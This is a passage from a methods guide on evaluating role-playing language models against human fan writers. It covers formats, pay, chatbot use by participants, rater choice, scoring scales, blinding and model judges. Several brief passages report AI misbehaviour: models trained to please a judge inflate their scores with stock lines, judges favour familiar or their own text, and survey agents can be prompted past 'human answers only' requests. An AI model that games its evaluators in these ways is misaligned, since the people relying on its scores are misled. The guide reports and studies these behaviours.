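Still, the finding about cohesion fits the wargame, where simulated teams hardly argued. *DEBATE* (2025) also reports that groups of role-playing models often agree too early, whatever views they started with. Its human baseline for such discussions is data from 2,792 Americans in small groups. This pattern, which a test with a single player could not have revealed, appeared in three quite different tasks, so it is probably real, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025.

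Differences in medium can make models seem less human than they are. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) found that human players answered the game master briefly and directly, while models wrote descriptive lines full of adjectives. But the human players were speaking rather than writing. Players who typed their lines might have used a few more adjectives, and would have been a fairer baseline.

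How closely a model resembles people also depends on whether the evaluator looks at the group or its members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight models with people in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. The model selected by the researchers reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation fell early and later levelled off, but it matched people less consistently at finer levels of behaviour. Such a model might help to predict how often a crowd cooperates, but it would be a poor stand-in for any one person. Cohen (2026) similarly objects in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange and varied people are.

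### What each format suits and costs

| Format | Suits | Main weakness | One independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Comparing many players on the same message | Hides repetition and loss of character | One reply, if each comes from a different player |
| Long dialogue with a fixed script | Comparing lines at the same point | Favours whoever wrote the script | One dialogue |
| Free conversation with a goal | Testing what a player can achieve with a partner who may refuse | Conversations diverge, and the partner affects the score | One conversation |
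| Game with a winner | Testing skill under fixed rules | Team results are hard to credit to one player | One game |
| Open-ended game | Studying how groups behave | Has no agreed standard of better play | One game |

The last column explains much of the cost. The wargame needed 214 experts to produce 48 team results. If each expert had instead replied to one message, the researchers would have had 214 results, but none would have shown how a team reaches a decision.

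Longer formats also take more time to rate. Raters of SOTOPIA conversations took 10 to 15 minutes on each and earned $12.40 an hour. At 15 minutes each, two ratings of all 60 conversations with human players would take 30 hours and cost $372. That is affordable, but a game of 502 turns would take far longer to read, and raters would probably tire before the end. Automatic measures of the text, like those in the Dungeons and Dragons study, avoid this expense but can't measure whether a long game was fun.

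For a companion like Gintoki, an evaluator with a modest budget could combine two formats. All twenty fans would write single replies to the same messages, which would show whether a typical fan writes better replies than the model. Six of them, chosen at random, would also hold free conversations of about thirty turns with partners who each have a problem to solve. This second part would be too small to detect modest differences, but it could show whether the model's Gintoki keeps suggesting a strawberry parfait late in a conversation.

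## Setting instructions, information and pay for the human players

After choosing a format, the evaluator must decide what the fans read before they write, how long they get and what they earn. These choices can raise or lower the human scores, and most have a counterpart for the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires evaluators to describe the human test's conditions, including the resources participants could use. Several conditions in the anime-fan study differed between fans and models or are hard to establish, which shows why such a description is needed.

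| Condition | Models | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A written prompt | The same text, possibly with extra suggestions |
| Character profile | An encyclopedia entry in the prompt | Unclear |
| Length | 50 to 150 Chinese characters | The same |
| Time | Seconds | No limit reported |
| Practice and feedback | Researchers rewrote the prompt after reading early replies | None reported |
| Chances to revise | None, though researchers later removed emoji and brackets | Not reported |
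| Memory of earlier scenarios | None in the published prompt | Whatever the fan remembered |

### What the fans were shown

Qiu and colleagues write in the main text that fans followed "roughly the same" instructions as the models, plus a few suggestions about conversation, but in an appendix they write that the two sets of instructions were identical.

The character profile matters more. The models' first prompt contained only the task and its rules. Some models wrote replies that said little about the character, and others made things up. One model had Natsume, a high-school student, recall guests who refused to pay when he ran a hotel. The researchers then added each character's entry from Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime and games, to the prompt. They report that this made all the models' replies more informative and reduced the inventions to some extent.

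It is unclear whether the fans saw these entries. The printed instructions end with a slot for the entry, so the fans had it too if their version really was identical. But the main text presents the entries as a way to improve the models. A fan working at home could also have opened the same page in a browser.

All five shortlisted models had the character's profile, yet four scored below the fans on character knowledge. If the fans wrote from memory, their result is impressive. But DeepSeek-V3's largest lead over the fans was in sharing the character's experiences, and a page of biography would help with that. An evaluator could measure the profile's effect by having both fans and models answer some scenarios with it and others without it.

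Rewriting the prompt also gave the models something close to coaching. A fan would get similar help by writing a few trial replies and receiving notes such as "use more of Gintoki's past". The researchers do not specify which scenarios they used for the models' early replies. If they used the same 60 as for the final replies, they also fitted the prompt to the test.

The published prompt has no place for a model's replies to earlier scenarios, so each conversation apparently started from scratch. A fan on her fortieth scenario as Taiga can remember that she has already used "Hmph" several times and try something else. This may explain part of the fans' large lead in diversity. An evaluator could measure how much by showing the model its previous replies and telling it not to repeat itself.

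### When identical treatment would be unfair

Some differences are necessary because people and models need different help to show what they can do. A fan needs time to think, breaks and a few minutes to learn the interface. A model needs none of these, but it may need a profile containing what a fan already knows.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on cognitive tasks, with and without a promise of money, and in some versions told the model it was a human participant. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1 and 68.6 per cent in all five versions. Offering the model the same bonus as the fans would therefore look fair but probably change nothing. The fans, however, might well change their effort if they were not offered the bonus.

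Human players and models should both get any help that reveals what the raters want. In the anime-fan study, a reply that shares no experience gets a middling score for experience sharing. If the prompt tells models to bring in the character's past, the fans need the same hint. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures who knew the scoring rules.

The right limits on reply speed and length depend on the claim being tested. A company testing whether its chatbot comforts people better than fans do should let the chatbot answer as it would in real use, while a researcher testing whether the chatbot chooses better words should hold it and the fans to the same length. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits erased the AI's lead over coached debaters, but the restricted AI's conversations were still longer, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7 for the debaters.

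Those experiments also show how to balance preparation. The AI's prompt used a strategy that earlier research had found to be the most persuasive. The debaters had paid research time and about five practice conversations, but no feedback on how far they had moved anyone's views until the later coaching, when they could read their old transcripts with the change in opinion marked on each. An evaluator who has spent a week improving a prompt should offer the human players at least some feedback before the test.

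### What the work paid

In the anime-fan study, the writers earned 600 RMB for 120 replies, or 5 RMB per reply. The raters earned 360 RMB for 360 dialogues, or 1 RMB per dialogue and about 0.11 RMB for each of the nine scores. Qiu and colleagues describe the pay as fair and at market rates, but they do not report how long the work took, so any estimate of the hourly wage depends on an assumed working speed.

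| Job | Assumed speed | Total time | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 3 minutes per reply | 6 hours | 100 RMB |
| Writer | 5 minutes per reply | 10 hours | 60 RMB |
| Writer | 10 minutes per reply | 20 hours | 30 RMB |
| Rater | 1 minute per dialogue | 6 hours | 60 RMB |
| Rater | 2 minutes per dialogue | 12 hours | 30 RMB |
| Rater | 3 minutes per dialogue | 18 hours | 20 RMB |

One minute per dialogue is hardly realistic for a careful rater, who has to read four messages and would have less than seven seconds per score even if reading took no time. Two or three minutes seems more likely, in which case raters would earn 20 to 30 RMB an hour, probably less than the writers.

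Raters apparently earned extra for scoring diversity. The study's total for rating is 18,720 RMB, and forty payments of 360 RMB account for 14,400 of it. The remaining 4,320 RMB comes to exactly 1.5 RMB for each of the 2,880 diversity scores, and each score required reading ten replies. The writers' wages are less certain because the cost table includes an unexplained 24,000 RMB. If twenty writers shared that sum, they earned 10 RMB per reply, and all the writers' wages in the table double.

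The evaluator can avoid this guesswork by timing a pilot. If fans take six minutes per reply on average and the evaluator wants to pay 60 RMB an hour, the rate should be 6 RMB per reply. Publishing the median time with the rate lets readers judge whether the pay encouraged careful or rushed replies.

### Fatigue over 120 replies

Writing 120 replies at five minutes each takes ten hours, all spent comforting people in the voice of one character. A fan who does this over a weekend will probably get tired, whereas a model writes its last reply under the same conditions as its first. If every fan works through the scenarios in the same order, the evaluator can't tell whether weaker replies near the end are due to fatigue or to harder scenarios.

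Giving each writer a different random order solves that problem. The evaluator can then compare early and late replies, and a limit of, say, fifteen replies per sitting should keep the difference between them small. Recording when each reply arrived takes no extra work and shows whether someone wrote the last forty in an hour.

If enough fans are available, it is better to split the work among them. Six fans could each play Gintoki in ten scenarios and write 20 replies, at the same total cost of 600 RMB (5 RMB per reply). This also prevents one clumsy writer from determining a character's human score. But raters could no longer compare diversity fairly, because six people will write more varied replies than one model. To compare diversity, the evaluator should match each fan's batch against a batch from one model.

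### Flat pay, hourly pay and bonuses

Flat pay per reply makes costs predictable but rewards speed. At 5 RMB per reply, a fan who takes three minutes earns 40 RMB an hour more than one who takes five, and a careless 50-character reply earns as much as a good 150-character one. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but lets players work slowly, so it works best in supervised sessions. A quality bonus rewards what the evaluator cares about only if the scores measure it. For example, fans who know that raters like references to the original work may put one, such as a strawberry parfait, in every reply.

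Researchers are divided on whether to pay bonuses. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that participants received base pay plus a bonus in 47 of 88 papers and base pay alone in the other 41. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants in the human benchmark earned $2 for finishing and up to $3 more for performance. The study had no group without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus helped.

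Studies that did make this comparison found small effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI assistance were right 67.3 per cent of the time without a bonus for accuracy and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the bonus affected whether one form of AI assistance showed a clear benefit. Giving raters search results and evidence significantly improved accuracy when nobody received a bonus, but not when everybody did.

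*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a uniform bonus made teams of people and AI less accurate than no bonus. A bonus aimed at cases where human effort was most useful made them slightly more accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. These tasks all had correct answers, so money may have a different effect on someone role-playing a character such as Gintoki.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are closer to role-play and had much larger rewards. Apart from the £1,000 top prize, the tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's. Someone who moved opinion half as far as the AI would get £7.50. The tournament winners' bonuses averaged about £8 per conversation, more than the £5.60 they earned from their £24 hourly wage over a typical 14-minute conversation.

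| Human persuaders | Hourly wage | Bonus per conversation | Shift in views (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About £8 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About £8.50 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | £30 | About £10 | 9.7 |

The AI beat all of these groups when it could write at its own speed and length, so weak incentives probably don't explain its lead. However, the table can't isolate the effect of pay, because the groups also differed in skill and preparation. The canvassers earned almost six times the tournament winners' hourly wage and did about equally well. Evaluators may have to pay high wages just to hire professionals. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe such a premium for credentialed people who evaluate AI, using data on more than a thousand professionals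 from the platform micro1. To measure how pay affects role-play, an evaluator would have to randomly assign fans to different pay schemes.

Without that evidence, evaluators should base pay on the claim they are testing. A large bonus would make fans a poor sample for a claim about ordinary behaviour, because fans in a group chat comfort one another without pay. If the claim is that a model beats the best that fans can do, the evaluator should pay well for their time and add a bonus based on blind ratings.

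### Consent and ethical review

Qiu and colleagues followed good practice by telling all their participants that the project was collecting role-play replies and ratings for research, and explaining how it would use the data. However, they do not mention approval by an ethics board, and their ethical statement concerns future users who might become too attached to an AI character, not the fans who did the work.

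The fans' replies are now in a public dataset. A consent form for such a study should tell writers in plain words that strangers will read and score their replies next to a model's, that the text will be public, and that companies may train models on it. Some fans would happily help with research but would object to training a chatbot to do what they do for fun. Writers also need a deadline for withdrawing, because nobody can recall a dataset after others have copied it.

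Review boards do not always require this much detail. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), participants shared their work records from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The researchers linked these to ChatGPT histories that the same people had donated to an earlier study. The consent form mentioned a possible connection to "prior research records" but did not mention the chat histories. The university's board approved the study, but many participants probably didn't realize that the phrase included their chats.

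Recording how people type needs explicit consent too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, told participants that they would record keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. They also paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. This protects honest participants who are wrongly suspected, and the evaluator can still leave suspicious replies out of the baseline.

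### When the human player uses a chatbot

If fans paste in chatbot answers, the effect on the human baseline depends on which chatbot they use. Suppose fans' own replies average 3.5 and the tested model scores 3.7. If a fifth of the fans' replies come from that same model, the human average rises to 3.54 and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. If they come from a stronger model that scores 4.6, the human average rises to 3.72 and people appear to outscore the tested model. In both cases, the "human" replies are also likely to become more alike.

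*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies. About 9 per cent had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, although the researchers had tried to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations on some measures. If 9 per cent of a sample has that advantage, the human average rises by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to hide a small lead for the model.

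The most recent figures come from Sehgal and colleagues, who could see what people asked ChatGPT while taking part in studies. The figures cover 712,930 submissions by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

| Source | People and period | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | The same 408 people | Used ChatGPT on a study at least once | 68% |
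| Sehgal and colleagues | 504 Prolific workers asked directly, July 2026 | Admitted ever using AI on a study | 11% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May to July 2025 | Participants with text they had not typed | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July and August 2025 | Participants suspected of using AI | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Amazon Mechanical Turk, July and August 2025 | Participants suspected of using AI | 84% |

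Workers' own reports of AI use vary. In a survey of about 800 Prolific workers described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third reported using AI for some of their answers, compared with 11 per cent in the table. The 1 per cent figure is better evidence because it is based on observed behaviour, but it may be too low, since three quarters of the 408 people also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see.

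The 1 per cent rate is also an average over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, and Sehgal and colleagues found that people used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks. Writing 120 replies is a long task and, with a bonus, a well-paid one, so an evaluator should expect a higher rate, though nobody has measured it for role-play. Just 5 per cent of the workers made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. In a study with twenty writers, the most likely outcomes are therefore that nobody relies on a chatbot or that one person does so for a whole character.

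### Prevention and detection

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the share of suspected AI users fell from 8 per cent to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27 per cent of participants still seemed to use AI, some apparently by disabling the block, and 29 per cent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

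Asking for human answers only can also stop software agents that fill in surveys on their own. In tests in February 2026, Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that included this request. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and 7 of those with the request, and Gemini's refused every survey. These agents have changed since, and a determined user could write a prompt to get around the request.

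Payment rules currently do little to enforce bans on AI. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the study had explicitly banned AI, and the participants were paid for all 60. An evaluator could pay everyone the base fee but make the bonus conditional on an agreed check, such as writing one more scene on a video call.

Keystroke records are more useful than reading the replies for detecting chatbot use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. Two human readers missed 11 of the people whom this method and the participants' own admissions had identified. The method can wrongly flag a fan who drafts in a separate document, so researchers should instruct writers to work in the text box. It also misses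 anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

Platforms have their own checks, but outsiders can't always test them. Prolific studied how well it can catch AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood, who objects that the company has a financial stake in the result and has not given external researchers access to its tool.

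A long role-play task helps with detecting AI use because each writer produces a lot of text. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across all of a person's answers as well as in single ones. Qiu and colleagues report no check for AI use by their fans. The fans' varied openings suggest that most wrote their own replies, but an average can hide one writer who didn't. Anyone with the public dataset could compare each character's human replies with the models' replies to the same opening messages, and look more closely at any character for which the two are unusually similar.

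## Choosing the raters and writing the rating scale

The same role-play reply can win or lose depending on who rates it, which qualities score highly on the scale and how easily the rater can guess its author.

### What each kind of rater can detect

| Rater | Well placed to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow fans | Wrong facts, or a line the character would never say | Habits that their own community enjoys |
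| Professionals | Weak technique, such as clichés or bad advice | Errors about a character they don't know |
| Ordinary readers | Whether a newcomer would like the reply | Errors about the character, and stock phrases |
| The person spoken to | Whether the reply helped and fitted their situation | How other players would have answered |
| Model judge | Broken rules on format and length | The difference between a stock phrase and good acting |

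A fan of *Toradora!* knows that Taiga insults people she likes, while a newcomer may mark her down as unkind. Neither can tell whether the reply comforted the person who received it. In the anime-fan study, GPT-4o wrote the user's messages, so nobody could tell, and the raters had to imagine whether the lonely student in the canteen felt understood.

*EmoHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, tries to fill this gap with simulated users based on 100 real profiles. Judged from the user's side, 20 models wrote empathetic replies but consistently failed to tailor their support to the individual. A rater who knows nothing about the user could easily miss that failure.

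How much text raters see also matters. *RP-Bench*, a hobbyist leaderboard, collects people's preferences on both single replies and whole conversations. Winning on single replies was a poor guide to winning on whole conversations. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.13, which is closer to no relationship than to the inversion that *RP-Bench* describes.

### Trained writers and general readers

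The clearest evidence that the choice of rater can change the result comes from literary imitation, a task similar to role-play. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. In a second test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

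Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 28 writers were the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific.

| AI excerpts | Readers | Chose the AI for style | Chose the AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained | 29% | 27% |
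| Instructions only | General | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 80% | 70% |

The percentages in the first two rows are calculated from the published odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but these readers chose the human excerpt only about two and a half times as often as the AI's. The figures differ because the paper divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's. In a choice between two excerpts, one set of odds is the inverse of the other, so the division squares the ordinary odds.

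The disagreement is still large. On the same 150 pairs, trained readers found the human writing better and general readers found the AI's better. A researcher who recruited only one group could have published either conclusion, depending on which group it was. With fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the AI's writing and differed only in how strongly. The two tests covered different sets of authors and models, which may explain some of that change, but the change is too large for this to be the likely cause.

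General readers are the better raters for a claim about what the public would rather read, and trained readers are better for a claim about craft. These general readers, however, were more educated than the public as a whole.

Two details of the design would suit role-play. Readers judging style had a passage by the real author in front of them, which helped those who had never read her. An evaluator could give ordinary raters a short scene with Gintoki from the original work. Readers also had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, which makes careless clicking harder.

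### When writers and raters share a community

Qiu and colleagues did not let fans rate their own replies, but writers and raters may still share tastes. If they all come from a forum where everyone loves jokes about strawberry parfait, raters may give a human reply a higher score for including one, even though other users might not enjoy it. A rater may also recognise a friend's writing style.

The shared taste could equally have helped the models, because the Moegirl profiles in their prompt gave them a list of the details fans find worth recording. Without a second group of raters, it is impossible to tell which side benefited more.

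The literary study has the same weakness, since its trained readers judged work by colleagues from similar programmes. They preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to their colleagues', so group loyalty can't explain all their choices. Shared taste might explain them, since the AI had learned from prizewinning authors whom the readers probably admire.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by recruiting writers and raters through different channels. It is more informative to also have a second panel, such as viewers who like the series but belong to no fan group, score a random subset of the same replies. If fans put the human player ahead by 0.2 points and the second panel puts the model ahead, the evaluator should report both results, because an average would describe neither group.

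### A scale that rewards naming facts

The anime-fan study scored character knowledge below 3 if a reply's knowledge was incorrect, exactly 3 if the reply showed none, and above 3 if it was correct. It scored experience sharing the same way. A reply can therefore lose points for leaving out the story, even when mentioning it would be unnatural.

Suppose a student has failed an exam and is afraid to phone home. One player answers as Gintoki: "Failed, huh. Ring your mum while she's cooking. Nobody can shout properly and watch a pan. Then get some sleep. You can go back to being a disgrace tomorrow."

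Another player writes: "Don't worry! Kagura and Shinpachi botch jobs at our shop all the time, and old Otose still chases me for the rent. I just eat a strawberry parfait and read *Jump*. Why not tell your family calmly and make a study plan?" Kagura and Shinpachi are Gintoki's young colleagues, Otose is his landlady and *Jump* is a comics magazine.

A rater who finds the first reply better acted and more useful might score them like this:

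| Quality | Subtle reply | Reply full of references |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | 4 |
| Fluency | 5 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Character knowledge | 3 | 5 |
| Speech style | 5 | 4 |
| Behavioural habits | 5 | 4 |
| Emotional value | 4 | 4 |
| Experience sharing | 3 | 5 |
| Demand matching | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.22 | 4.22 |

The subtle reply scores higher on four qualities and lower on two, but the two replies have the same average. Without the two qualities that reward references, the subtle reply would average 4.57 and the other 4.00.

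Real replies in the study differ in the same way. In a printed set of eight replies as Violet, the letter writer, DeepSeek-V3 mentions her job title or employer every time. At least three of the fan's replies to the same messages contain nothing from the story. Under the rules, those replies could get a score of no more than 3 for character knowledge, however much they sounded like Violet. Players had instructions to bring in the character's experiences "when relevant", so a fan who left out a memory because it seemed out of place followed the instructions but lost the chance of a higher score.

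However, this bias doesn't explain the study's main result. If the overall average leaves out character knowledge and experience sharing, DeepSeek-V3's lead over the fans falls only from 0.15 points to 0.13, and all six players keep their ranks. The two qualities may also have influenced the other scores, since a rater impressed by a reference to Otose may score speech style more generously, and the published averages can't rule this out.

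A better scale would penalise too many references as well as too few. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests how well models use what they know about a user, has judges mark whether each reply uses that information too little, too much or appropriately. People can make this kind of judgement fairly consistently. When two annotators decided how much weight each fact about a user deserved, they agreed substantially (weighted kappa 0.71, a measure explained below). On a scale like this, the first Gintoki reply could get full marks and the second could lose some for its five references.

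Evaluators can find such problems with a small test before the study. They write a few pairs of replies like these, decide which reply in each pair is better, and have two or three people rate the replies using the draft scale. If the worse reply wins, the scale needs changing.

### Blind rating and how it leaks

Raters' beliefs about the author affect their scores, as the couple-therapy study showed. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concluded that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

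Raters who aren't told who wrote a reply may still be able to tell from the text. Qiu and colleagues removed emoji, brackets and line breaks from the models' replies, but other clues remained. In the printed Chinese replies written as Taiga, the fan marks pauses with the ellipsis character, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max use three full stops. The fan's replies are also generally shorter. When playing Violet, DeepSeek-V3 begins six of eight replies with the equivalent of "I understand your", followed by a word such as "troubles".

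The scale also weakened the blinding. To score fluency, raters had to decide whether a reply sounds "like a real person and not like an AI". They were therefore guessing whether an AI wrote the reply while they scored its other qualities, and raters who suspected an AI could have lowered all their scores. Asking this question in a separate round at the end would be safer.

Evaluators can standardise punctuation and layout, as long as they do so for people and models alike. This also hides failures to follow formatting instructions, so they should first score the original replies for format. A length limit helps hide who wrote a reply only if people and models both write close to the limit. Giving each rater fewer dialogues from the same source makes that source's habits harder to learn. After scoring everything, raters can guess who wrote each reply, and evaluators can report how often they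 were right.

Stock phrases are harder to deal with because they are part of the writing. In the literary study, the detection program Pangram identified 97 per cent of the AI excerpts written from instructions only, but just 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. Trained readers liked an instruction-only excerpt less when Pangram rated it more likely to be AI-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16 per cent of that link. General readers did not penalise detectable AI text.

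It is hard to tell whether trained readers rejected clichés as bad writing or as signs of a machine, since a cliché can be both. An evaluator could test this by adding human excerpts that contain the same clichés. If raters dislike those just as much, they are probably responding to the writing.

### Model judges and human players

When the comparison includes people, a model judge has to score both human and model replies accurately. Zhou and colleagues tested this in SOTOPIA, the study in which players pursue private goals, by comparing GPT-4's scores with those of human raters on 200 conversations. In the table, 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

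| Quality | Correlation when models played | Correlation when people played |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | Not given |

GPT-4's scores matched the human scores less well on four of the six qualities when people were playing. Zhou and colleagues write that the correlation dropped on every quality except the goal, but their figures show that it also rose for social rules.

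The human study had only 60 conversations, with at most 80 human-played characters, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The most convincing difference is the drop for financial benefit. People also played only the 20 tasks selected for being hard for GPT-4, while models played the full range. The judge's difficulty may therefore have come from those tasks rather than from the players being human.

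Model judges may also be unfair to people by favouring text that is familiar to them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges recognised and favoured their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the judge. A fan's odd or abrupt reply is probably less familiar to a model than another model's polished one. If so, using a judge from a different company would not fully solve the problem.

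### Recognising the speaker

*PersonaEval* tests a more basic ability. A judge reads a line of dialogue with the line before it and picks the speaker from four or five candidates. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time, while the best model, a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time.

However, people and models did not answer the same set of questions. The researchers had kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-Max, gave the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent or less. Models answered all 28,565 questions, while 20 students answered 50 that DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently but wrongly. The researchers call this a conservative choice, because people did well even where a strong model failed. But a model is more likely to be confidently wrong when a question contains a misleading clue than when it is ambiguous. The 50 questions may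 therefore include few that are hard for everyone, and people might score lower on the full set.

The students were right 93 per cent of the time on 45 questions from novels but 60 per cent of the time on three from Chinese screenplays, about the same as Gemini's 60.3 per cent on all the screenplay questions. Three questions are too few to draw a conclusion about screenplays, and the overall human figure mostly reflects performance on English novels. At least one question may also have a wrong answer key. In a printed example from *A Storm of Swords*, Tywin Lannister is marked as correct, but according to the accompanying explanation only Tyrion fits.

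There seem to be no published PersonaEval scores for newer models, but other studies suggest that newer judges are better. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three annotators in 90 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the aspect of character play being judged. Some comparisons were probably easy, such as those between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o. Both studies checked the judge on models' replies, so they do not show whether it would be fair to a human player.

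Newer judges don't do well on every task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a judge's scores correlated with the average score from three human raters at 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Running a poor judge several times doesn't help. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models gave very stable scores but agreed with people only to a limited extent.

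### Five doctoral students as a check

Model judges can also reward the wrong things. *TRACE Bench* warns that a judge may blend fluency, length, theatricality and faithfulness to the character into one impression. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to raise a judge's score. The scores went up, but the models kept producing stock gestures and lines that would suit almost any character.

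They developed a training method to counter this and had five doctoral students who were familiar with role-play tasks evaluate it. The students, paid $15 an hour, compared conversations from the same 20 scenes and recorded a win, tie or loss. The new method won 70 per cent of comparisons with the untrained models and 55 to 60 per cent of those with other training methods.

This panel was much smaller than the anime study's, which had forty raters, but its task was narrower. Raters only had to decide which of two conversations better embodied a character, so they didn't need to agree on what a score of 4 means. But they gave one overall verdict covering four qualities, so the results can't show which qualities improved. The panel was suitable for checking whether one training method beats another, but it would be a poor choice for judging whether a model plays Gintoki better than a fan does,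 unless the students knew *Gintama* well.

### What agreement between raters establishes

Researchers usually report how well their raters agreed. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two raters gave the same score, but this can be misleading. Suppose two fans each mark 90 of 100 replies as in character. If they marked replies at random at that rate, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

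kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the fans agree on 84 of the 100 replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

Careful raters can still produce a low kappa. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a researcher and a model judge agreed on 58 per cent of one set of comparisons, for a kappa of 0.12. The paper attributes this partly to pairs in which both answers were equally good or equally bad. Two equally good replies from Gintoki would cause the same problem, which is a reason to allow ties.

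Raters who agree poorly as individuals can also be reliable as a group. In the literary study, kappa for the quality of excerpts written from instructions only was 0.41 among trained readers but 0.08 among general readers. Two general readers would thus choose the same excerpt only about 55 per cent of the time. But each pair of excerpts had 19 general readers and only three trained ones. A standard formula estimates how closely the average of a panel would correlate with that of another panel of the same kind:

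panel reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the agreement between two of them. Using kappa for r gives a reliability of roughly 0.62 for the 19 general readers and 0.68 for the three trained ones. The two panels were about equally reliable, even though they reached opposite verdicts.

Averaging over many replies has a similar effect. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and model judges often disagreed about individual responses, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, but they agreed substantially better on the average scores for each of the 25 models. Such model judges may be reliable enough to rank players but not to decide whether a particular reply is good.

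Agreement coefficients from different studies are hard to compare. SOTOPIA's human raters reached 0.50 on Randolph's kappa, which measures agreement on scores, while the anime fans reached 0.55 on a weighted Kendall's tau, which measures only agreement on order. Most coefficients are also higher when the replies in the sample range from terrible to excellent than when all are decent.

Even a high agreement coefficient doesn't show that the raters are right. Forty fans from the parfait forum might agree almost perfectly because they have the same tastes. To check for this, an evaluator can include a few replies with deliberate errors, such as a Taiga who doesn't recognise her closest friend. If the raters all score those replies highly, their agreement isn't evidence that they know the character.

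## Testing whether the difference between model and human is real

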